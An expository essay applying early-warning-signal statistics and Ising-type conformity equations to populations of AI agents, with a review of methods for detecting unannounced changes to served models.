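# Telling a model update from a loss of stability in populations of AI agents

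## Stability, warning signs and model updates

An early warning signal is a statistic, computed from a system's recent history, that tends to rise before the system changes abruptly. The two most widely used are variance, which measures how widely a quantity swings around its usual level, and lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation of each observation with the one before it. Ecologists and climate scientists developed these signals for systems whose thresholds nobody can see in advance, such as lakes, fisheries and ocean currents. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews the best experimental support. This includes yeast cultures whose variance and autocorrelation rose near the density at which they collapse, and a whole lake that showed the signals after researchers added a predator, with a neighbouring lake as the control.

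The same statistics can track an agent population: many AI agents that act on one another, observed through an aggregate such as an average price or the share holding an opinion. Here there is a complication that lakes do not have. On a particular day, somebody can replace or alter the model that drives the agents, and the change can reach thousands of them within hours. The term "model update" covers any change to the served model, or to what surrounds it (the system prompt with its standing instructions, filters, routing, tools), that alters how the agents behave. After an update the two statistics may rise although the population is no nearer to a threshold. They may also stay flat while it moves closer. An analyst who sees a rising indicator has to work out which of these stories is true, and the first step is to be exact about what "stability" means. ("Model" always means the AI model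 below. Mathematical descriptions of a population go by "equation" or "fit".)

### Recovery rate and the fold equation

A population's resting state is the level at which its aggregate settles when nothing disturbs it. The recovery rate is how fast the aggregate returns to that level after a small disturbance. A bifurcation is a parameter value at which the resting state disappears or stops being stable.

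The simplest equation in which a resting state disappears is the fold equation:

dx/dt = r − x²

The state of the system is x, and r is a parameter set by outside conditions. The state stops changing when r − x² = 0, which happens at x = √r and x = −√r. If x is displaced from √r by a small amount y, then dy/dt = −2√r·y − y². For small y the y² term is negligible, so the displacement shrinks at the rate 2√r, called the recovery rate and written α. Near −√r the sign flips and displacements grow, so if a disturbance pushes x below −√r, x keeps falling and does not return.

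As r falls towards zero, the resting state and the edge move closer together and the pull back to rest weakens. The two merge at r = 0, and below that the resting state no longer exists. The fall of α towards zero as r approaches zero is called critical slowing down.

Small disturbances hit real systems all the time, so slowing recovery can be observed without an experiment. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) applies the fold equation to a large system of ocean currents. For steady random noise of intensity σ², its approximation gives a variance of σ²/(2α) around the resting state and a correlation of exp(−αΔ) between observations a time Δ apart. Both increase as the recovery rate α falls, because the effects of each disturbance last longer. These effects accumulate, which raises the variance, and they keep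 the system closer to its recent state, which raises the autocorrelation.

| r | Recovery rate α = 2√r | Variance | Autocorrelation at Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 σ² | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25 σ² | 0.82 |

Because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of r, much of the slowing comes late. At r = 0.25 the system has gone three quarters of the way from r = 1 to the bifurcation, but its recovery rate has only halved. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for variance, which grows as the inverse square root of the remaining distance near a fold, and as the inverse of the distance itself for several other types of bifurcation.

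Noise can also make a system collapse before it reaches a bifurcation, and this may well happen when the bifurcation is close. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a formula for the average time until noise alone causes the collapse. With σ = 0.1, this is about 130 time units at r = 0.04, but at r = 0.25 it is so long that the risk is negligible.

### From hourly data to warning indicators

Monitoring data arrive at regular intervals, so the working equation moves in steps:

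x(t+1) − μ = φ(x(t) − μ) + noise

The resting level is μ, and φ is the share of a deviation that survives one step. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes 1 − φ as the proportion of the distance from equilibrium that decays at each step. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) links φ to the continuous version through φ = exp(−αΔ), so an estimate of φ gives the recovery rate α = −ln φ/Δ. A fold bifurcation corresponds to φ = 1.

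If the noise at each step is independent and has variance s², the variance V of x satisfies V = φ²V + s², because each step shrinks the old deviations and adds new noise. So V = s²/(1 − φ²). The lag-1 autocorrelation is φ.

The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example. A thousand AI purchasing agents buy goods for different firms, and each reacts to what the others offer. An observer records their average offer every hour, scaled so that its normal variance is 1. Normally φ = 0.5, which makes s² = 0.75, and a deviation halves in an hour. Suppose the agents start to recover more slowly while the hourly noise stays the same. At φ = 0.8 a deviation takes about three hours to halve, and the variance is 2.08. At φ = 0.9 it takes between six and seven hours, and the variance is 3.95.

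The observer does not know φ and has to estimate it from a rolling window of the most recent observations. The window has a fixed length, which is 200 hours for the purchasing agents. Every hour, the observer drops the oldest observation, adds the newest, and recalculates the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation. These two values, plotted over time, are the warning indicators.

Dakos and colleagues show the standard procedure on simulated data. They raised the grazing pressure on a plant population step by step until it collapsed, at about step 970 of 1,000. They then took the part of the series before the collapse, subtracted a smoothed trend, and computed the indicators in windows of 485 points. They measured each indicator's trend with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when a series always rises. For autocorrelation, τ was 0.944. This is a very clear warning, but warnings are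 easiest to detect in simulated data with a steadily changing parameter.

Indicators scatter even when nothing changes. With φ = 0.5 and 200 observations, the standard error is about 0.06 for the autocorrelation and 0.13 for the variance, so an autocorrelation of 0.6 or a variance of 1.2 is an ordinary reading. Neighbouring windows also share 199 of their 200 hours, and a chance excursion can therefore last for days and look like a trend. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen require the gap between a reading and its baseline to exceed about two standard errors of each, added together. By that rule φ would have to climb to roughly 0.72 before the autocorrelation of a single window gave the purchasing agents away, and to roughly 0.82 before the variance did. (In the ocean record the order was the other way round, and variance needed the shorter window. Which indicator is quicker depends on the system.)

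All of this assumes that the parameters stayed nearly constant throughout the window, since the window uses 200 past hours to describe the present one. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen state this assumption explicitly for a window that is "short enough". *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems* describes it as using past states of one system in place of many copies of that system observed now.

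### A gradual fall or a dated jump

Du Plessis and colleagues list the conditions that must hold before slowing can be read as a sign of an approaching bifurcation. The system must be passing slowly through a bifurcation at which a stable state loses its stability. The noise must be simple and small, and there must be enough data, sampled often enough. The outside forcing must also change "not only slowly but with consistent trend". They had the climate in mind, where greenhouse gases build up over decades, but a model update violates this last condition.

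As a population approaches a bifurcation, its recovery rate falls gradually. A model update comes from outside the population and changes one or more parameters abruptly, on a date that someone could in principle record. It may change the resting level, the noise, the way the observer measures the population, or the recovery rate itself.

The last possibility is the hardest to tell from a real approach to a loss of stability. If the purchasing agents drift from φ = 0.5 to φ = 0.8 over 3,000 hours, φ moves by only 0.02 within any single window. That is well inside the sampling error, so assuming φ is constant does no harm. If an update instead produces the whole change between one hour and the next, the window takes in the new behaviour one hour at a time, so both indicators climb for eight days and then level off. Halfway through, when the window holds 100 hours from before the update and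 100 from after, the expected autocorrelation is about 0.70 and the variance about 1.54, and neither figure describes the old population or the new one.

A rising indicator is poor evidence of a gradual cause, at least when the rise lasts about as long as the rolling window used to calculate it. A plateau after the rise is more informative. A population still approaching a bifurcation keeps recovering more slowly from disturbances, whereas one that changed once should stay where the update left it, unless something else is also changing.

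Both explanations can be true at once, and there is some experimental evidence that changing what surrounds a model, such as its prompts, can change a population's stability. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town of agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agents worked in factories, exchanged messages and gifts, attacked one another, and dropped out when they could no longer cover their daily needs. The researchers compared unaltered towns with towns in which each agent had a 50% chance of receiving a prompt that rejected a particular human value. They measured the lag-1 autocorrelation of the population's size, using only runs that did not collapse. They also estimated the gap between the stable population level and the level below which the town dies out.

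| Condition | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Gap to the edge (agents) |
|---|---|---|
| No value prompt | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Rejects benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 |
| Rejects power | 0.989 | 11.2 |
| Rejects tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 |

When autocorrelations are close to 1, small differences between them correspond to large differences in recovery rate. The recovery rate is α = −ln φ, where φ is the autocorrelation, so a rise in φ from 0.985 to 0.993 roughly halves it. In the fold equation, the recovery rate and the gap between the resting state and the edge both equal 2√r, so the two measures should move together, and they did in all three altered towns.

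The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. If the φ equation held exactly, the town that rejected tradition would still show a correlation of about 0.68 after nine days, but Zhang and colleagues found that it had turned negative by then. Their runs also started with anywhere from 3 to 33 agents, so part of the measured correlation probably reflects movement towards the resting level rather than recovery around it. The results also compare separate towns that had different prompts from the first day, rather than one town before and after a prompt change. Still, one short paragraph of instructions, given to about half the agents, was enough to remove most of the town's margin or add a little to it.

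### Slowing without a tipping point

Even if the analyst has ruled out a model update and the recovery rate really is falling, a collapse is not necessarily coming.

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, tested this with an equation for vegetation under grazing. Its behaviour depends on the carrying capacity, the amount of vegetation the land can support. At a capacity of 10, rising grazing pressure leads to a fold and a sudden collapse. At 5.2 the decline is sharp but continuous. At 2 the vegetation thins out smoothly, with no bifurcation. They estimated both indicators from 200 points at each level of grazing, and both rose in all three cases. In the smooth case, the recovery rate fell to a minimum above zero partway through the decline and then rose again, and the indicators rose less steeply than in the other two cases.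 That difference is clear when the three cases are charted side by side, but an analyst with one population can't make that comparison.

Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, using a simple equation for the Atlantic overturning circulation. Adding fresh water led to a tipping point when the feedback between salinity and the current was strong, and to a smooth, reversible change when it was weak. Variance, autocorrelation and an estimate of the recovery rate all gave statistically significant warnings in both cases. These indicators detect growing sensitivity to disturbance, which can also rise temporarily while a system moves to a harmless new state. The purchasing agents might move from one customary price to another as costs change, take longer to settle during the move, and return to the old price if costs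 return to their old level.

Abrupt change can also occur with no slowing beforehand, and Boettiger and colleagues collect cases of this. A large push from outside can cause such a change, and so can certain bifurcations that involve no gradual loss of recovery. In one equation for a hunted population, variance falls as the threshold gets closer. A flat indicator is therefore weak evidence of stability, especially in a population that outsiders can alter overnight.

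Even when a bifurcation does lie ahead, the standard indicators do not measure the absolute distance to it, as Rietkerk and colleagues point out. Kéfi and colleagues conclude that most indicators are meaningful only relative to a baseline. A lake's own past can serve as that baseline, but an agent population's past can do so only as far back as the last model update, because earlier readings may describe agents that behaved differently.

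## What a model update changes in a population of agents

In the equation for the purchasing agents' average offer, the recovery rate depends only on φ, the share of a deviation that remains after an hour. Whether a model update changes φ depends on what produces φ.

Suppose each agent starts from the customary price μ, adds a fraction b of the gap between last hour's average and μ, and then adjusts for that hour's news from suppliers. Averaging over the thousand agents gives the same equation, with φ = b. So φ is the weight that agents put on one another's behaviour, which is what "feedback" means here.

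### Four kinds of change

A level jump moves μ and nothing else. The new model might open every negotiation two units lower, for example.

A noise change alters the random disturbances. If the new model reacts more strongly to supplier news, the hourly noise gets larger. If it also keeps notes between hours, it may react to the same news twice. The noise is then correlated from one hour to the next, so a high value tends to follow a high value.

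A measurement change happens outside the market. For example, the new model might write "about forty" where the old one wrote "40", so that the observer's software misreads some offers that the other agents understand.

A feedback change alters b. For example, the new model might carry 80% of last hour's gap into its next offer, up from half under the old model.

The table gives the long-run values of the two indicators, once the rolling window holds only readings from after the update.

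| Update | φ | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Level jump of any size | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance doubles | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Noise gains a memory (hour-to-hour correlation 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Independent reading errors with variance 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Feedback rises | 0.8 | 2.08 | 0.8 |

Comparing two copies of the population shows why only the last update changes φ. Both copies receive the same news, but the average of one is pushed a unit above the other. Subtracting one copy's equation from the other's cancels the resting level and the noise, whether or not the noise has memory. The remaining gap shrinks to φ times its previous size every hour. Misreading the offers has no effect on either copy, and only b determines how fast the gap shrinks.

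An update can also make the noise correlated from one hour to the next. If that correlation is ρ, the autocorrelation of the average is (φ + ρ)/(1 + φρ). Both indicators then rise, much as they do under stronger feedback, although the population recovers from a push just as fast as before. An update can make several of these changes at once. For example, a new model can open lower, react more to news and follow the other agents more closely.

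### Feedback in the majority-force equation

The weight b is invented, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) measured something very close to it in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. They gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless labels. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and replied with the opinion it supported. Agents had no memory and did not see their own current opinion. The researchers kept swapping the labels at random so that a model's preference for one label would not matter.

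Write m for the current majority: the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the group size N. It is 0 at an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent adopted the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the majority force, controls how steep it is. When β is 0, the agent chooses between the two options with equal probability, and when β is very large, it joins even the slimmest majority.

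Call N replies a round, so that each agent answers once per round on average. The majority then changes at the rate

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

Near an even split, tanh(βm) is approximately βm, so dm/dt = −(1 − β)m and the recovery rate is 1 − β. If agents ignored each other and chose at random, an imbalance would decay at a rate of 1. Copying the majority reduces that rate by β.

The noise comes from chance in the individual replies, and it is smaller in larger groups. Near an even split it gives m a variance of about 1/(N(1 − β)). For a population of 1,000:

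| β | Recovery rate | Recovery time (rounds) | Autocorrelation between rounds | Variance of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.005 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | none | none | none |

(Recovery time is the time a deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its size.)

At β = 1.2 the recovery rate is negative, so a small majority grows instead of fading. Nothing pushes the population either way at an even split, still, but it cannot stay there. Within a few tens of rounds it moves to a state where about 83% of the agents share one opinion. Itkin (2026) proves in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that the even split loses stability at exactly β = 1, whatever the group size.

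If β rose slowly from 0.5 to 1.2, both indicators would climb on the way and an observer would have some warning. An update can make the same change in one step. The population then never spends time at the values in between, so its recovery does not slow beforehand. The indicators are not very alarming afterwards either. Around the new majority, the recovery rate is 0.32 and the variance is about 0.0018, slightly lower than before the update.

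### When the agents also have a preference

Real questions are seldom as neutral as two letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore added a bias h towards one of the opinions:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Level and feedback now have separate parameters, but their effects overlap. The recovery rate becomes 1 − β(1 − m*²), where m* is the resting majority, so anything that moves the resting level also changes the recovery rate. For example, giving neutral agents with β = 0.8 a bias of 0.1 moves the resting majority from 0 to about 0.33 and raises the recovery rate from 0.2 to 0.29. The level can jump without changing the recovery rate only where the agents' response is close to a straight line.

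Bias also brings back the fold. When β is above 1 and the bias is small, a population has two resting states, one in line with the bias and one opposed to it. The opposed state disappears in a fold once the size of h exceeds

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This limit is 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.14 at β = 1.5. Suppose agents with a bias of 0.2 have settled on the opinion they would not choose by themselves. At β = 2 they stay there. An update that lowers β to 1.5 removes that state, and the population swings to the other side. So weaker feedback can also cause a collapse, and an analyst has to know which resting state the population occupies before calling a feedback change dangerous or safe.

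### Measured differences between models

De Marzo and colleagues found that β depends on the model and, for most models, falls as the group grows. They also calculated that β must be at least about half the natural logarithm of N for a group of N agents to reach full agreement in a reasonable time. We can therefore estimate a model's β by finding the group size at which it only just meets this requirement, though the estimate applies only to that size.

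| Model | Group size | β |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,000 | above 3.5 |

Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, never reached agreement in groups of 50. OpenAI's version names date the GPT-4 Turbo in this experiment to 9 April 2024 and the GPT-4o to 13 May, five weeks later. GPT-4o had the weaker majority force, and a group of a few hundred agents that moved to it from GPT-4 Turbo would have gone from reliable agreement to a disagreement that practically never resolves.

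Itkin repeated the measurement in 2026 with the same prompt and six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slim majorities at every group size, so their β was too large to estimate. A DeepSeek chat model's β stayed at about 1.9. GPT-4o's β was about 7 in small groups and declined as groups grew, and Itkin put its critical size at around 900 agents, the point where β falls to 1 and any majority dissolves. Staying below that size is a much weaker requirement than reaching full agreement, so the figure is consistent with the earlier 80. Itkin also warns that the method overestimates β in small groups.

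The most useful result for an analyst comes from an experiment in which Itkin gave GPT-4o the count of each opinion along with the list of names, and β no longer declined with group size. Itkin concludes that the model has trouble identifying a slim majority in a long list. I consider that explanation open, because GPT-4o did well on long lists when asked only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues had found much the same in their own counting test.

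Whatever the cause, adding one sentence to the prompt changed how strongly the agents followed each other, even though the model stayed the same. De Marzo and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested five wordings of their prompt. The wording made little difference for GPT-4 Turbo, but under two of the five, Llama 3 70B's response curve no longer fitted the equation at all.

Nearly all of these values are above 1. An even split that slowly weakens therefore occurs in weaker models or very large groups, while groups of current models more often settle into a lopsided majority. When β is far above 1, stronger feedback barely affects recovery. Raising β from 2 to 3 increases the recovery rate around the majority only from 0.83 to 0.97.

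### Richer settings and newer models

Equations of this type, which physicists call Ising equations and first used for magnets, also work when agents argue with each other. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated about 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents, that exchanged messages about maths problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had friendly and unfriendly contacts, and the fit gave each kind its own weight. These are the weights on a friendly contact:

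| Model | Maths problems | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 1.76 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.99 |

The weights are on a different scale from β, so only the comparison between models carries over, and there the weights differ by up to a factor of three. With all four models, indecision was unstable and communities moved towards consensus or entrenched division. The equation predicted agents' next opinions on new questions with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. It did about as well (80% to 82%) in a community of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Communities with the same agents, contacts and question often ended up in different patterns when El and colleagues ran them again, so a different outcome after an update is weak evidence that the update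 caused it.

Swapping the model can also change where a population settles, even if single agents look the same. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents tried to pick the same word, with points for matching and a memory of recent encounters. The study covered four models and eleven word pairs, with 1,000 runs each in populations of 24. The researchers recorded each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and simulated the runs from those. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although agents with an empty memory had nearly identical preferences. Larger populations were more predictable. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement chose the same word, but that size ranged from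 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The number of resting states can also differ between models. In 2026 experiments, De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, using groups of 50 agents. For more than 60% of the pairs, the values for Gemma 3 27B were in the region where a population can stay locked into the opinion its agents are biased against. The share was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. On one question about gender, groups running Gemma 3 27B could lock in this way, but groups running Llama 3.1 8B could not.

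The evidence is mixed on whether better models strengthen or weaken feedback. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models follow the majority more closely. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found less herding in more capable models. They ran 168,480 agents on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Each model had one world in which agents saw nothing of each other's choices, eight in which they saw how many recommendations each song had, and eight in which the list was also sorted by that number.

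In every model, seeing the counts moved recommendations away from the independent ones. Models without a reasoning mode moved 2.4 times as far as reasoning models when the counts appeared alone, and 3.2 times as far when the list was sorted. With sorted lists, models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to diverge less (correlation −0.85). The difference in tasks probably explains the disagreement. An agent choosing between two arbitrary letters has only the majority to guide it, whereas a capable model can judge lyrics for itself. If so, the same upgrade could strengthen feedback in one population and weaken it in another.

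GPT-5 came close to the human benchmark for herding with sorted lists, but GPT-5 nano was the only reasoning model that did not herd less than every non-reasoning model. A provider that starts routing some requests to a smaller model may therefore change the feedback without releasing anything new.

It is also not possible to tell from a setting's name which parameter it changes. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) fitted an Ising-type equation to debates among agents on 11 models. Sampling temperature divides the conformity term in that equation, so raising it weakens feedback, even though temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is and so sounds like a noise setting. In Okawa's experiments, low temperatures turned slight individual biases into near-unanimous agreement, and higher ones prevented it. Other groups saw little effect.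 De Marzo and colleagues found no substantial difference between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0, and Hashemi and colleagues found no reduction in herding when they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7. Okawa also found that models with additional training to follow instructions often differed from their base versions in bias and conformity, which is about as close as this literature comes to a before-and-after comparison.

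A single value of β is a simplification even for a fixed model. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked agents on a Mistral model whether they would share a post, given how many of their contacts had done so. With 2 of 10 contacts sharing, the probability was at most 0.01. With 20 of 100, the same fraction, it was between 0.20 and 0.94 depending on the post. They could predict the tipping points of 1,000-agent networks from responses measured for each number of contacts, but responses that ignored the number of contacts gave wrong predictions. A published β is therefore a poor substitute for a measurement on the population's own task and network.

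All these studies compare different models, or one model under different conditions, in simulated populations. None follows a live population through successive versions of its model. They show that replacing a model can change feedback several-fold, but not how much a routine update changes it.

### When many agents change at once

The observed effect of an update also depends on how many agents it reaches and how quickly. Suppose each agent's output has a standard deviation of 10 and the agents are nearly independent. The average of 1,000 agents then has a standard deviation of about 10/√1,000, or 0.32. A provider-wide update reaches all agents on a provider's model at about the same time. If it shifts the output of 60% of the 1,000 agents by 1, the average shifts by 0.6, almost twice its standard deviation.

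For a single agent, this is a tenth of a standard deviation. Its owner would need about 800 outputs from before the update and 800 from after it for the shift to reach two standard errors. The population average moves by 0.6 in one step, which is 1.9 standard deviations of that average. Averaging reduces the agents' individual variation but not a change they share, so the shift is easier to detect in a larger population. With 10,000 agents, the same update would move the average by 6 standard deviations.

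Detecting the shift depends on the agents being nearly independent. If the outputs of each pair of agents have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average more than triples, to 1.05, and the shift of 0.6 is easy to miss. Agents that respond to each other, or to the same news, will usually have some correlation.

If the owners of those 600 agents instead switch on their own schedules over six months, the average ends up in the same place but moves by only 0.003 a day. Over a 200-hour window that adds up to 0.03, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The change looks like drift and has no single date.

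Timing matters even more for feedback. In Okawa's equation for mixed groups, each type of agent contributes its own tanh curve in proportion to its numbers. Near an even split, only the slopes of these curves matter, so the population's β is the average over its agents. If a population starts at β = 0.5 and an update raises an agent's β to 1.2, the average is 0.92 once 60% of the agents are updated. The even split is still stable, but the recovery time has risen from 2 rounds to 12.5. When about 71% are updated, the average reaches 1 and the even split becomes unstable.

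Rising variance and autocorrelation warn of a bifurcation when agents switch models one by one over months, because the population approaches the bifurcation gradually. If all the agents switch in the same hour, there is no gradual approach to detect. Staggering a release would give these indicators time to respond, provided the rollout takes much longer than the rolling window.

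## Finding out when the model changed

Comparing a population before and after an update requires knowing the update's date, so the analyst's first task is to build a dated record of every change that could have altered the agents, preferably before looking at the warning indicators. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes by layer. The model layer is the weights, the numbers that training sets. A provider changes them by training the model further, or by storing them at lower numerical precision to save money. The system layer is what surrounds the weights, such as the system prompt and the amount of computation allowed per answer. At the surface layer, a model offered under one name can behave differently in a chatbot and through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model.

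An update is silent if the provider does not disclose it with a named version and an effective date. By this definition, a new filter can be a silent update even if the weights have not changed.

### What a version name leaves out

The model name in the agents' own logs may not reveal when the model changed. Many names are aliases, which the provider can point at a different model. Others are snapshots, names meant to denote one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so logs from that period would show one name throughout.

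Their paper, from August 2026, scores nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts, which serve models from several developers. These are some of the results for the nine:

| What the company offers | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Documentation of snapshots that users can select | 5 |
| A central map from each alias to its current snapshot | 2 |
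| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the one in the safety report | 0 |

One person assigned the scores and a co-author then audited the evidence, so a borderline score could be wrong. The zero is more reliable, because they searched for counterexamples. They also found that changelogs cover launches and prices much better than changes in an existing model's behaviour. None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot disclosed which snapshot it ran on.

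Even with a snapshot name, users have to rely on the provider's claim that the model hasn't changed, and the name doesn't specify the system layer. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently on the two. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, which lets users confirm later that the deployment is identical. Most companies don't offer this kind of verification, although it is technically possible.

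Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how much can happen without a new model name. In the spring of 2026, three changes made Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and two related products worse for some users:

| In force from | Ended | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium |
| 26 March | 10 April | Earlier reasoning deleted from idle sessions, and through a bug on every later turn as well |
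| 16 April | 20 April | System prompt limited the length of answers |

Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The API was unaffected, so the changes that spring could have affected a population of agents running through Claude Code but not one calling the same Claude model directly through the API.

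Operators can fill some of these gaps by keeping their own records. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends running a fixed set of tasks several times and storing the results with the model's name and the time. In the paper's small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, although the model's name hadn't changed. The paper suggests a silent infrastructure change as the cause. That may be right, but some of the other prompts also passed in one run and failed in another without any such explanation, so a single failure doesn't show when a model was updated.

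### Detecting unannounced changes with probes

Outsiders can look for silent updates by repeatedly sending a model the same short prompt and testing whether the answers have changed. But even an unchanged model gives slightly different results from one request to the next, because it shares its servers with other users' requests and successive requests may run on different hardware.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities behind the answer instead of the answer itself. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these. The procedure is:

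1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and store the log probabilities of the top candidates (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat this to get a sample from each of two periods, and average each token's log probability within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token. The mean of these differences is the score. If three tokens moved by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.2.
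4. Pool the two samples, split them at random many times, and recalculate the score. The p-value is the share of random splits that score at least as high as the real one.

They tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with changes ranging from one step of extra training to the removal of all the weights. With ten requests per sample, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.915. This is the probability that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself, and guessing would give 0.5. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. A method using benchmark questions reached an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332 a year.

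The number of false alarms depends on where the analyst sets the threshold, so an AUC is not an error rate. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, testing an unchanged model every hour would raise about 440 false alarms a year. For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared each run of 24 hourly readings with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if the score was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). All but three of the suspected changes were at endpoints serving models with public weights. They found none at 19 OpenAI endpoints and two at four Azure endpoints. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers had asked about earlier suspected changes, but two companies declined to give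 details and two did not reply.

The main drawback is that most APIs don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of reachable endpoints returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts called Border Inputs, for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely output.

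A tie is useful because of how models choose tokens. Each candidate i has a score zᵢ, and at temperature T the model picks it with probability

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, their split shifts from 50:50 to about 50.2:49.8, which is practically impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the favoured token appears 99.995% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the weights becomes easy to detect at a prompt where the top tokens tie, and nearly impossible to detect where one token clearly leads. Rounding and fluctuations between requests produce plenty of ties in practice, even though exact ties should hardly ever occur in theory.

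To find Border Inputs, the researchers sent large numbers of one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept the ones that produced more than one answer. They then stored 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check collects three new answers per prompt and compares their distribution with the reference.

When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three draws agree by chance a quarter of the time, which makes an unchanged model look as if it had lost the tie. This happens on all five prompts at once in about one of every 1,000 checks. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so in live use the researchers required a shift to last at least four days. Misses are harder to quantify because they come mainly from updates that leave the ties intact.

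| | Log-probability tracking | Border Input tracking |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | An API that returns log probabilities | Visible first word of the output, and at least one Border Input |
| AUC in tests on small models | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Yearly cost of hourly checks | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Live monitoring | 189 endpoints, over 4 months | 53 endpoints, 23 days |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |

(The two AUC figures come from different sets of models, so the small gap between them means little.)

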